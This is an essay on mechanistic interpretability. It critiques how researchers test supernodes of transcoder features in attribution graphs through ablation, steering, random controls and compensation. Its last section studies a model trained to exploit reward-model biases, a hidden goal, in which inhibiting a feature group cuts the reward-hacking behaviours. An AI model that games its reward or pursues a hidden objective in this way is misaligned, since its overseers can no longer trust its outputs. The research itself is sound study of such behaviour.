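
The researchers also tried to turn a dog into a cat. In the graph, a feature that is active on the word "dog" holds the cat features down, so they inhibited this suppressor as well as the dog features:

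| Features inhibited on dog prompts | Steering factor | Images with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dog features | −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Cat suppressor | −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Both | −20 for dog, −30 for suppressor | 13 of 36 |

Inhibiting either the dog features or the suppressor alone did not produce a cat. Inhibiting both did in about a third of the images, even at weaker settings. Because the settings differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution exactly, but weaker inhibition of the dog features seems unlikely to explain the cats.

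A group of features may also succeed because it is larger than a single feature. Mazur and colleagues checked this with prompts for objects in unusual colors, such as a white stop sign, which the model tends to draw in red. They inhibited one feature for red together with three others. The requested color appeared in 82.1% of images when the other three came from the graph and in 76.7% when they were features that tended to be active at the same time as the red feature. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

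The graph's advantage was that its features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7% for the features chosen by co-activation. They did worst on "a blue strawberry on a white plate", destroying the strawberry in all 30 images. Red is part of what makes a strawberry recognizable, so inhibiting the features that link red to strawberries removed the fruit along with its color.

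## Whether a successful intervention confirms the grouping

When Mazur and colleagues tried to change the colors of objects in generated images, features from the graph worked about as often as features chosen only for being active at the same time. Someone who had tested just one of these groups could easily have concluded from its success that those particular features belong together.

The reasoning behind that conclusion takes several steps. Suppose an experimenter tests a "Texas" supernode with six features:

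1. The experimenter ablates the six features and nothing else.
2. The model stops answering "Austin".
3. So the six features together have a specific role in producing "Austin".
4. So each of the six contributes to that role.
5. So the six belong together as one unit.

If ablating a supernode of six features makes the model lose its answer, showing that the group has a specific role still requires a comparison with other groups, because ablating six unrelated features might have had the same effect. Even if the role is real, the result doesn't show that every feature contributes, because the experimenter measured only their combined effect. The features could also all contribute without forming a unit, for example if one supplies the state and another supplies the fact that the answer is a capital.

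The graph lists each member's edges, so a researcher can see which features it attributes the effect to. But inhibiting the whole supernode tests only the total. If the graph attributes 3 units to each of two features, but one of them supplies all 6 in the original model, the result of the joint experiment still matches the prediction.

### Three groups with the same joint effect

Suppose "Austin" leads the next most likely token by 4 logits. The table shows three possible groups, with invented contributions to that lead that simply add up:

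| Contributions of the members | Lead after ablating all | Lead after ablating one | Lead after ablating all but one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | −2 | 1, whichever it is | 1, whichever remains |
| 6 and five zeros | −2 | −2 for the working member, 4 for an idle one | 4 if the working member remains, −2 if an idle one does |
| 9 and −3 | −2 | −5 for the supporter, 7 for the opponent | 7 if the supporter remains, −5 if the opponent does |

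Ablating the whole group puts "Austin" 2 logits behind in every case. But in the pair of equal members, ablating either one alone doesn't change the answer. In the group of six, only one feature has any effect. In the last group, one member reduces the lead of "Austin", so leaving it out of the ablation would produce a larger effect.

Opposed members can also hide a group's importance completely. If one contributes 5 to the lead and the other −5, ablating both leaves the lead at 4, even though ablating either one alone changes it by 5.

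These tests need M = 0, or at least a report of the lead as well as the top answer. At M = −1, inhibiting either of the two equal members reduces the lead by 6 and changes the top answer, which would wrongly suggest that the model needs both members.

### Members that overlap

Ablating features one at a time is less informative when they can substitute for each other. Suppose that two features in a group of six both represent that the state is Texas, that either is enough, and that the other four have no effect. Ablating any single feature leaves the lead at 4, so all six seem to have no effect. The experimenter can find the two that matter by ablating five features at a time, sparing a different one each time. The model keeps its answer only if the spared feature is one of the two.

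*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) measured this kind of overlap by scoring interactions between pairs of cross-layer transcoder features in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. A feature for words starting with J and a feature for the name "Jacob" scored about −0.375, a sign that they supply much of the same evidence. The J feature and a detector for given names scored about +0.156, meaning they strengthen each other. A researcher could reasonably group all three into a "Jacob" supernode, and the effect of ablating one would depend on whether the other two were still active.

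*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested eight sets of three related features in a model trained on gene activity in cells. It measured all seven possible ablations of each set: three single features, three pairs and the full set. Joint effects were smaller than the sum of the single effects, and the gap grew with the number of features. For pairs, a companion study had found a median ratio of joint effect to sum of 0.74. At that ratio, two features that each reduce a lead by 3 would together reduce it by about 4.4 instead of 6.

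An older test deals with overlap by removing other components first. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, works out who receives something in a sentence, using a circuit made of attention heads. For each component v, the researchers looked for a set K of other components such that removing v made a difference once K was gone:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

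Here C is the circuit and F measures how strongly it favors the right name. Two interchangeable features would pass, because each becomes important when the other is in K. A feature with no effect would fail for every K. The researchers found a suitable K for every head, though some heads contributed little. The test gives the experimenter a lot of freedom, since a component passes if any K works, and the researchers had to choose some sets carefully.

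A group can also fail when any single member is removed but still work when several are removed together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such a circuit misleadingly appears to be as small as possible. For example, the members contributing 5 and −5 cancel out, so removing both leaves the total unchanged, while removing only one changes it. The paper therefore defines a stricter standard, under which the circuit must fail if any subset of its members is removed.

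That standard takes many ablations to check. A supernode with six features has 63 possible subsets to ablate, and one with 20 has more than a million. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) made the check feasible by training models further so that a behavior depended on very few connections. Ablating those connections jointly gave a very clear result on the same sentence task. Removing the whole circuit lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, while removing equally many random connections left it at 0.98.

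The researchers then took 19 circuits with up to 13 connections each and tested every subset of each circuit's connections. Eleven circuits needed every connection. The other eight contained a smaller set that still worked, and in seven of them the researchers could remove one to three connections. In models without the extra training, the matching circuits had at least 68 connections, too many to test this way. Supernodes contain features, not connections, but there is no obvious reason to expect a group that someone drew by eye to have fewer unnecessary members.

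Most published supernode experiments change the whole group at once. In one exception, the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature separately, but too strongly to show how much each one normally contributes.

### Comparing the group with random groups

Tests of individual members don't show that the group has a specific role. To show that, the experimenter needs to know what effect intervening on other groups would have had.

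*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests a candidate circuit statistically by drawing random circuits and counting how often the candidate does better. The same idea works for supernodes. Suppose an experimenter wants to show, at the usual 5% level, that fewer than one random group in ten does as well as the "Texas" group. Testing 29 random groups is enough if all of them do worse, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

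The random groups have to match the supernode in size, layer and influence. Inhibiting 40 features will probably disrupt the output more than inhibiting six, and late features affect the output more directly than early ones. Most features in a graph contribute very little, so a supernode could have a larger effect than a random group simply because the researcher picked strong features.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the rhyme-planning experiment on open models by injecting features at different positions in the poem. As a matched control in three cases, it replaced the injected feature with each of ten random features from the same layer. At the final position, the random feature sharply raised the probability of the token it most promotes in 10 of 10 draws for Gemma, 9 of 10 for Llama and 6 of 10 for Qwen. A spike at that position is therefore weak evidence of planning, because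 most features would produce one.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo ran the most extensive controls for supernodes. Their method, probe prompting, sorts features by how they respond to related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". An early write-up relied on graph scores and comparisons between prompts, with no interventions. The June 2026 version adds 44,596 swap interventions on Gemma-2-2B.

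Each swap inhibited the groups for one answer at M = −2 and activated the groups for another at up to 20 times their recorded strength, with attention free to change. A swap counted as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. One control used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. The other took the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups.

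| Questions about | Labelled groups | Random groups | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups had more chances to succeed than the controls, because their figure is the best result from seven combinations of groups, while the random figure is the best of three draws and the influence control used a single set. With one fixed setting, the labelled groups installed the right state capital in 31.4% of swaps and the random groups in 4.6%. That 4.6% seems inconsistent with the 0.7% in the table, since the best of three draws shouldn't do worse than a typical draw, but the gap between labelled and random groups is large on either figure. For painters, the difference between the labelled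 groups and the most influential features wasn't statistically significant, in a comparison that covered only 56 pairs.

Removing the original answer was much easier. With the fixed setting, the labelled groups removed the original state capital in 92.8% of cases and the random groups in 83.4%. In the other three domains, the random groups removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. For books, the random groups removed it in 88.1% of cases and the labelled groups in 64.4%.

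So the disappearance of an answer is poor evidence for a grouping. The comparison may exaggerate the problem for Anthropic's experiments, which often used a handful of features at M = −1. Birardi and Paulo's swaps often involved well over a hundred features, and the random version presumably also activated unrelated features at 20 times their strength, which could disrupt the answer without any inhibition. A specific new answer, such as "Sacramento", is still safer evidence.

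Getting the new answer doesn't show which features belong in the group either. In one set of swaps, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name the founder of Facebook. Activating the group's 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features failed at all four strengths they tried, and only the full set of 67 worked. This doesn't show that all 67 belong, because they tested no set sizes between 10 and 67. Perhaps 15 features would have been enough. A different set of five might also have worked, since they chose the smaller sets by influence and the most influential features weren't necessarily the ones that identify Facebook.

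A failed swap is just as hard to interpret. For questions about books, activating the groups for the book and its author worked in 66.7% of cases. Adding the group for the character named in the question reduced the success rate to 5.6%. A single supernode containing all three groups would therefore usually have failed, even though the book and author groups together usually worked without the character group.

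### Rival groupings of the same graph

Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with a hand-made version of the Dallas graph. They started from each of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". The groups they inhibited always came from their own method, so only the activated features differed:

| Features activated | States where it worked (of 49) | Average number of features activated |
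|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Hand-made groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| Hand-made groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 | 100 |

The shuffled version used the same 22 features as the hand-made one but mislabeled them, so the experiment activated the wrong features for each role. It failed completely, which is good evidence that the labels reflect real differences between the features.

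In the first two rows, groups of about four features and groups of nearly a hundred worked about equally well, which makes it hard to infer from a successful swap which features belong in a group. Either the human annotator left out dozens of features that belong, or the automatic method included dozens that don't, or some of both, and we can't determine which from the swaps.

An abandoned version of the influence control supports the same conclusion. Birardi and Paulo at first let the control use their labels, so that the experimenter could pick out, say, only the state and capital features from the most influential ones. This worked for 63% of states with the top 21 features, 69% with the top 100 and 82% with the top 200, which matches the rate for the automatic groups. Birardi and Paulo reasonably discarded this control as unfair because it used the labels it was supposed to do without.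 But its results also suggest that sorting features into the right roles matters a lot, and that the exact list of features in each role matters much less.

All of this concerns one target, Dallas, where about 90% of the top 21 features were already in the labelled groups. Influence might predict group membership less well in other graphs.

### Clustering by inputs and outputs

ADAG, the method of Arora and colleagues, forms groups without looking at what features mean. It works on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gives each neuron two profiles. One records how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely next tokens. For every pair of neurons, the method compares the input profiles to get a similarity a, and the output profiles to get a similarity c. It sets negative values to zero and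 combines them as

2ac / (a + c)

Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 score about 0.85. If they respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, so that c is −0.8, the score is zero. With a plain average of rescaled similarities, that pair would get a middling score and might be grouped together. The method averages the scores over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into a chosen number of clusters.

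With 64 clusters, 0.0% of the pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3% to 22.5% for three standard clustering methods. This measure leaves out pairs with opposite effects on only some outputs, such as a pair whose effects match on "Austin" but are opposite on "Texas". The method can therefore prevent the worst cancellation, but members of a cluster may still have opposite effects on a particular token.

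On the question about the state containing Dallas, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating most clusters hardly changed that, but three stood out:

| Cluster ablated | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" rises to 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The three ablations change the output in different ways, and each change fits the cluster's label. Without the cluster that promotes capitals, the model outputs the state. Without the Dallas cluster, it is uncertain which state is relevant. The many clusters with no effect serve as an informal control. They show that ablating just any cluster doesn't produce these changes, and the method keeps cluster sizes fairly even. However, they don't match the three clusters in influence, and many concern other states.

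Because Arora and colleagues ablated whole clusters in these experiments, the results don't show how many of the neurons in "Dallas Texas" are responsible for the fall to 52.7%. The clustering does add a fixed rule for grouping neurons, which prevents anyone from moving a neuron after seeing a disappointing result and lets other researchers rebuild the same groups.

### Grouping by a language model

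Patel and colleagues group features by meaning. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini describes each feature, proposes groups for the 50 most influential ones, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups.

Automatic groups were compared with hand-made groups for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick its one member from ten features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for hand-made groups, 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22.1% for random groups, where guessing would give 10%. In a second test, the model had to recognize text that activates a group's features, and it scored 81.8% for hand-made groups and 81.7% for automatic groups.

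The automatic method's higher score on the first test isn't surprising, because the method groups features by their written descriptions and the test measures whether a reader can match those descriptions. A human annotator who also looks at the graph might group features that do the same job but have different descriptions, and would lose points for it. Because the scores measure whether a group makes sense to a reader, they don't show whether its members work together in the model.

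After forming the groups, Patel and colleagues intervened on those that the method had found for the intermediate state or country in questions about capitals. Setting such a group to 0× lowered the probability of the right answer, and setting it to 2× raised it, including on questions that the model had originally got wrong. The increase is the more persuasive result, and it supports the group's role as the middle step. But they used random groups as a comparison only for the interpretability scores, so the steering result has no random baseline.

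### Taking the same group to new prompts

If features form a natural unit, they should keep working together when the prompt changes. Mazur and colleagues tested this by taking two groups of features from the graph for one baseball-bat prompt and inhibiting them on 16 prompts.

Arora and colleagues ablated the same clusters on questions with the answers "Sacramento" and "Atlanta". Ablating the cluster for capitals worked well on both, and the model answered "California" with a probability of 87.1% and "Georgia" with 96.5%, just as it had answered "Texas".

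If the neurons in the cluster "not[southern capitals]" suppress the names of southern capitals, ablating them should make "Atlanta" more likely. Instead, "Atlanta" received a probability of 26.6%, somewhat below the roughly one third it received under most of the other ablations. "Austin" did become more likely on the Dallas question, so the label fits that case, but it doesn't seem to describe what these neurons do in general.

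The effects of city clusters also varied. "Dallas Texas" had a large effect on "Austin", but ablating "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points below its usual level. The California cluster may lack some important neurons, or the model may have another way to reach Sacramento.

In Birardi and Paulo's data, features often changed groups between prompts. When a feature appeared in the graphs for two different US states, it stayed in the same group 76.6% of the time. It moved to the corresponding group for the new state in 16.2% of cases and to an unrelated group in 7.3%. For books, features moved to an unrelated group in 39.7% of cases, though the keyword matching Birardi and Paulo used may partly explain this.

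Between the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 15 features moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", and four moved from "Texas" to "California". A feature that belongs to "Texas" in one graph and "California" in the other isn't specific to Texas. It may represent US states in general, or something about the form of the question. Inhibiting it on the Dallas prompt could still weaken "Austin", so an experiment on that prompt alone wouldn't reveal that the label is wrong.

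### Whether a grouping only has to be useful

Imperfect groups can reasonably be defended because a supernode is a simplification that a researcher makes for one claim about one prompt, and it only has to be good enough for that claim. If the claim is that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, it doesn't matter that five features in the "Texas" group have no effect. The hand-made and automatic Dallas groups fit this view, since both were good enough to produce "Austin" despite their very different sizes.

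The defence works for claims about a group's total effect on the output, but it is weaker when the group's own activation is being measured. Suppose "Texas" has six features, each with an activation of 10, and only one of them responds to "Dallas". Inhibiting "Dallas" switches off that feature, and the plot shows "Texas" at 83% of its original level. The other five features mask the effect, so a researcher would conclude that "Dallas" has little to do with "Texas", when it completely controls the only feature that matters.

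If inhibiting a group does nothing, the group may be irrelevant, or its members' effects may cancel out. Researchers need to test the members individually to rule out cancellation before they can call the grouping good enough.

Usefulness on one prompt is also too easy to achieve. A group labelled "Texas and cooking" could combine the single "Texas" feature that affects the output with five cooking features that have no effect on this prompt. Ablating that group would remove "Austin" just as well as ablating a sensible one. Most people would still reject the label, because they expect the members of a supernode to have something in common beyond this one experiment. But that expectation is a claim about other prompts, and the defence was meant to rely on this prompt alone.

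A researcher who relies on the defence should therefore claim only that these features together help produce this answer. Supporting a stronger claim about a small group wouldn't take many more experiments. A supernode of six features would need 41 extra runs on the same prompt: six that ablate one feature alone, six that ablate the other five, and 29 that test matched random groups.

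## Partial, missing and off-target effects

Intervening on a supernode can have a weak effect in the expected direction, no effect, or an effect only at an extreme steering factor. It can also change an output or another supernode that the graph doesn't connect to the one being steered. Only some of the possible causes count against the graph. An effect may be weaker than expected because the graph leaves out part of the mechanism, or because some features in the supernode have no effect or counteract the others.

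### Weak effects in the right direction

A weak effect may fall short of what the graph's numbers predict, or only of what a researcher expects from interpreting the graph. If the researcher thinks the model gets to "Austin" by way of "Texas", they would expect ablating "Texas" to remove "Austin". But if the "Texas" supernode supplies only 2 of a target's 10 units, the graph predicts a fall to 8. If the supernode supplies 6 and the target still falls only to 8, the graph is wrong about something.

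Inhibiting a supernode can leave the model's answer unchanged because a parallel path still supports it, which is consistent with the attributions in the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found such paths in Gemma-2-2B, where some go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the path through "Texas".

The supernode may also be missing features. If the transcoder has ten "Texas" features and the researcher finds only six, the other four stay active during the experiment. To check for this, the researcher can search the unpruned graph for features with similar connections, add them to the supernode, and see whether the effect grows by the amount predicted from their edges.

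Error nodes are a third possibility, because constrained patching leaves in place the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues compute a completeness score, the fraction of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by the nodes' influence. Their CLT graph for "Examiner interviews are available via telephone" scored 0.80, so error nodes supplied about a fifth of the input. A researcher could calculate the same fraction for a single target group. If error nodes supply half of the input to "say Austin", the survival of "Austin" is weak evidence about the "Texas" group.

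Weak effects are easy to overrate. One measure in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* counts a swap as a recovery if the new answer's logit rises above its unsteered value at any position in the continuation. If the edit only added noise, so that the logit was equally likely to rise or fall at each of five independent positions, the swap would still pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Such a criterion is only useful when reported with the pass rate for random groups.

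### No effect

Sometimes an intervention does nothing because the features only look relevant. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model was asked the color of grass. Both were in the middle layers, were active on text about green, and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

The idle feature feeds into features for hexadecimal color codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Someone who tested only this feature on the grass question might have concluded that the model doesn't use a representation of green to answer it.

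Looking at what a feature connects to helps only slightly to avoid this mistake. The researchers collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each set affecting the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the average rank of the feature that affected the answer was 0.446 when the model was given example texts and promoted tokens, and 0.355 when it was also given the downstream features.

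Frozen attention can hide an effect completely. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B when asked in which year World War II ended. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and activating them on option C made the model answer "C". With attention frozen, as in the standard procedure, the same intervention couldn't change the answer, so an experimenter might have dismissed features that matter a great deal.

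In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of influence directly by changing features only in the part of the calculation that determines which tokens attention heads attend to. Changing the "correct answer" features there altered which option the model chose. On the French prompt for the opposite of "small", inhibiting the "opposite" features in the same part of the calculation made "large" much less likely, and the model began to predict synonyms of "small" such as "faible". This supports the suspicion that attention was one reason the antonym swap needed such a strong intervention.

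### Compensation

The model may also react to the intervention in a way that offsets its effect. Suppose ablating a group removes 6 units from a target, but also allows a previously inactive feature to activate and add 4. The target then falls by only 2. The graph correctly described the group's effect on the original prompt, but it was wrong as a prediction of what would happen without the group.

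Ameisen and colleagues tested how well graphs predict such experiments overall by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the change in later features was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence score and no ablation effect, so complete compensation seems uncommon for single features, at least over the short range of layers they edited. It could still occur for a whole supernode, where the disturbance is larger.

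Attention heads can compensate too. Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3–10% of the heads to stop Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many. They suspect a "hydra" effect, in which a later head starts attending to a token when an earlier head stops.

One general test for compensation is to repeat the intervention while holding other components at their original values. If the effect on the target grows, those components were opposing the change. The components that respond may not be in the graph, so the experimenter has to check components outside it too.

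Models sometimes take many tokens to compensate for an intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), models steered off topic sometimes interrupted themselves and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. Llama-3.3-70B did so explicitly in 3.8% of cases. AE Studio's web summary of the paper attributes the recovery to 26 features that detect off-topic text. Ablating random features that were active about as often left the rate at 4.2%. An experimenter who reads only the final answer could miss a steering effect that was obvious in the first few words.

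### Effects that need extreme strength

If an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect, a negative factor can make up for the missing part. Let c be the share of a mechanism's effect that runs through the group. Setting the group to M removes (1 − M) · c of the effect, so removing all of it takes

M = 1 − 1/c

If the group carries half of the effect, a factor of M = −1 is equivalent to ablating the whole mechanism. If it carries a third, the factor has to be −2, and if it carries a sixth, −5. Negative factors are therefore reasonable in principle, but their size implies how much of the mechanism the group is missing. If a negative factor is needed because the group lacks some members, the factor required to change the answer should move toward zero as the researcher adds them.

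The test is unfair if a researcher keeps strengthening the inhibition until the answer changes and then counts that as a success. Suppose "Austin" leads by 4 logits and a group contributes only 0.1 to that lead. By the graph's arithmetic, the answer changes once M falls below −39. Almost any group with a small effect in the right direction would pass this test. The group may still matter, as with "say _A", which needed −5 because it has only one feature, but the changed answer no longer distinguishes an important group from a trivial one.

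Negative values also take the model outside its normal range, because a transcoder feature's activation is never below zero. The graph describes the model at M = 1. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that a feature's effect on the outcome can vary with the steering strength s, so a slope measured at one strength may misrepresent the whole range. It therefore adds up the slopes along the way:

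(1/ΔL) · ∫ (∂L/∂A) · (∂A/∂s) ds

L is the measured outcome, ΔL is its total change, and A is the activation of one intermediate feature. The integral runs from no steering to full steering and gives the share of the change that passes through that feature.

A simpler check for supernodes is to test small changes as well as large ones. The graph's predictions should be most accurate near M = 1, so a wrong prediction at M = 0.9 is stronger evidence against the graph than one at M = −5. If the effect stays close to the prediction as M falls to 0 but suddenly grows below that, the extreme setting has probably caused some other effect.

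Very strong steering can also change the topic of a response. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, a response that had used both "he" and "she" switched to gender in nursing at a steering factor of 5, and to gender representation in education at 12.

However, injecting a feature strongly doesn't always produce the intended result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised harmful request that Haiku began to answer before refusing. When they injected a feature for the specific request at 10 times the activation it naturally reached later, the model could refuse immediately. Other features for the same subject never made refusal the most likely response at any strength the researchers tried, and raised its probability to at most 6%. This comparison makes the result of the tenfold injection much more convincing.

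### Changes the graph didn't predict

If nearly every supernode weakens after an intervention, the cause may be normalization. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10, and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of the same length. The new length is about 14.1, so normalization shrinks the original contents to about 71% of their former size, and features unrelated to the edit receive less input. A random edit of the same size would have the same effect, so it is a good control.

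A change in one unexpected place is more likely to come from a particular feature in the supernode. Some features have several meanings, such as the one in the "Michael Jordan" group that is more active on "synergy". Amplifying the group also amplifies the unrelated meaning, which could activate features outside the graph. Repeating the experiment without that feature would show whether it caused the change.

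Whether attention is frozen can even reverse an intervention's effect. In the response to the disguised request, Haiku breaks off with "However" and refuses at the start of a new sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues set the "new sentence" features to zero, the model mostly refused directly, without writing "However", if attention was frozen, but kept complying if attention was free to change. Both results are valid, but only the second shows what happens when the rest of the model can respond.

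An effect can also contradict a group's label. Arora and colleagues steered clusters of neurons on a prompt that elicited unsafe advice about medication in 28% of 50 samples:

| Cluster label | Unsafe answers at M = 0 | Unsafe answers at M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The first cluster behaves as its label suggests. Ablating it makes unsafe answers much more common, though it also raises the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. The "medication safety deflection" cluster has a similar label, but ablating it eliminates the unsafe answers. Perhaps the model needs those neurons to discuss the medication at all. Reading the responses would help settle this.

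The last cluster seems to increase unsafe answers both when ablated and when amplified, which a linear effect could not do. But the rise from 28% unsteered to 38% at M = 2 may be noise, since each rate has an error bar of 6 percentage points. The rise to 56% after ablation is less likely to be noise, and it contradicts the cluster's label.

### Michael Jordan's sport

The 18L model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph, one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts at the name and promotes basketball in particular. Ameisen and colleagues found that the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups had comparatively little effect on each other.

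The small effect of "Michael Jordan" on "sport" fits two parallel paths to "basketball", though it would count against a single chain from the name to "sport" to "basketball". The effect of "sport" on the name is much less informative, because the name comes before "sport" in the prompt.

Because attention was frozen, this experiment couldn't detect whether the name influences which tokens the model attends to when it processes "sport". Repeating it without freezing attention would be a fairer test of whether the paths are independent.

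Inhibiting both groups together would also help. If ablating one lowers the logit by 3 and ablating the other lowers it by 2, ablating both should lower it by 5 when they act through separate paths whose effects add. The "basketball discussion" features lie on the path from the name, and suppressing them also has a large effect. Ablating them along with the name should therefore produce less than the sum of the separate effects, since one ablation already removes part of what the other would.

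### Adding 36 and 59

Inhibiting the final-6 features made Haiku answer "36+59=" with 98, and inhibiting the final-9 features made it answer 91. Only the last digit is wrong in each answer, which fits the graph's separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues also inhibited the features for the approximate size of either number, which weakened the approximate-size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

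The idea that the model doubles the remaining digit, which would give 98 and 92, has much less support. If all nine wrong digits were equally likely, at least one of the two predictions would come true about 21% of the time (1 − (8/9)²). Another explanation is just as easy to invent: if the digits sat on a circle and negative steering pushed the last digit toward the opposite side, 5 would move toward 0. The observed digits, 8 and 1, are both within two steps of 0, but so are five of the nine wrong digits. Ameisen and colleagues rightly advise taking such interpretations of the digits "with a grain of salt".

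The model's confidence in 98 is more puzzling than the digit itself, because removing information about the last digit should make the model unsure of it. Inhibiting the features for adding a 6 to a 9 has roughly this effect, spreading the answers over a range of 5. But inhibiting the final-6 features, which feed into those addition features, produces a confident wrong answer, so it must do more than switch off the addition features.

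A previously inactive feature for adding 9 to 9 may have switched on, or the negative factor may have supplied misleading information about the digit. To test the first explanation, the experimenter could look for newly active features and ablate them along with the final-6 group. Running the experiment at M = 0 would test the second, since confidence in 98 should disappear if the negative factor caused it.

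The transcoder may also describe addition in the wrong terms. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs show separate features for combinations of digits. If the helix account is right, inhibiting a few features could distort a shared structure and produce a digit that the graph does not predict. Repeating the experiment on many pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 would show whether the answer 98 is part of a pattern or specific to this prompt.

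### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The "known answer" features could make Haiku invent a sport for Michael Batkin, but the "unknown name" features couldn't make it refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport. In the graphs, the "can't answer" features are active by default when Haiku answers as an assistant, and the "unknown name" features strengthen them.

The second result looks like a failure of the graph, but a threshold could explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "can't answer" features need a pre-activation above 1:

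| Prompt and intervention | Default input | "Unknown name" | "Known answer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, unchanged | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Batkin, "known answer" added | 5 | 3 | −12 | −4 |
| Jordan, unchanged | 5 | 0 | −12 | −7 |
| Jordan, "unknown name" added | 5 | 3 | −12 | −4 |

Adding "known answer" features to the Batkin prompt switches "can't answer" off and changes the model's answer. The same connections are present in the Jordan prompt, but adding "unknown name" features there doesn't raise the total input to "can't answer" enough to switch it on, so the answer stays the same.

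If this explanation is right, the pre-activation of "can't answer" should rise on the Jordan prompt even though its activation stays at zero. Inhibiting "known answer" at the same time should let the "unknown name" features have a visible effect. If the pre-activation doesn't change, the supposed connection is probably too weak to matter.

Other results suggest that removing the suppression is important. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". They also asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named one he didn't write. The "known answer" features were only weakly active on this prompt, but inhibiting them substantially strengthened the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse.

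The threshold can't explain everything. Lindsey and colleagues report that these experiments generally needed strengths well above the features' original activations, and they conclude that their features and connections capture only part of what happens in the model. Even if the "can't answer" features do activate for Jordan, they still have to outweigh two paths that promote "basketball". Experimenters should therefore measure these features as well as the reply, to find out where the effect stops.

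### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. Those researchers first trained the model on fictional documents about the biases. After they then trained it to exploit some of the biases, it began exploiting others as well.

One transcoder feature was active almost only on text about the fictional study or its biases. However, when Lindsey and colleagues tried 100 short prompts, it was active on all of them in conversations with an assistant and on only one without the conversation format. They grouped it with five similar features and inhibited the group.

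One untrained behavior was to add a rhyme about the task after writing a poem. Inhibiting the group lowered the probability of this behavior from about 48% to about 12%, so the group clearly contributes, but some of the mechanism may lie outside it. The transcoder may also lack relevant features, because Lindsey and colleagues trained it only on pretraining text, so it couldn't learn features specific to the later training. A transcoder trained on both kinds of text might reveal them.

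Inhibiting the group had a larger effect when the user asked about law schools. Before the intervention, 42% of 50 responses ended with advice to call 9-1-1 about crimes, and 56% ended with encouragement to vote. Inhibition reduced these shares to 6% and 0%. The combined share fell from 98% to 6%, a more than 700-fold drop in odds, compared with about sevenfold for the rhyme. The comparison is rough because the steering strengths may have differed, but it suggests that the rhyme has more support from outside the group.

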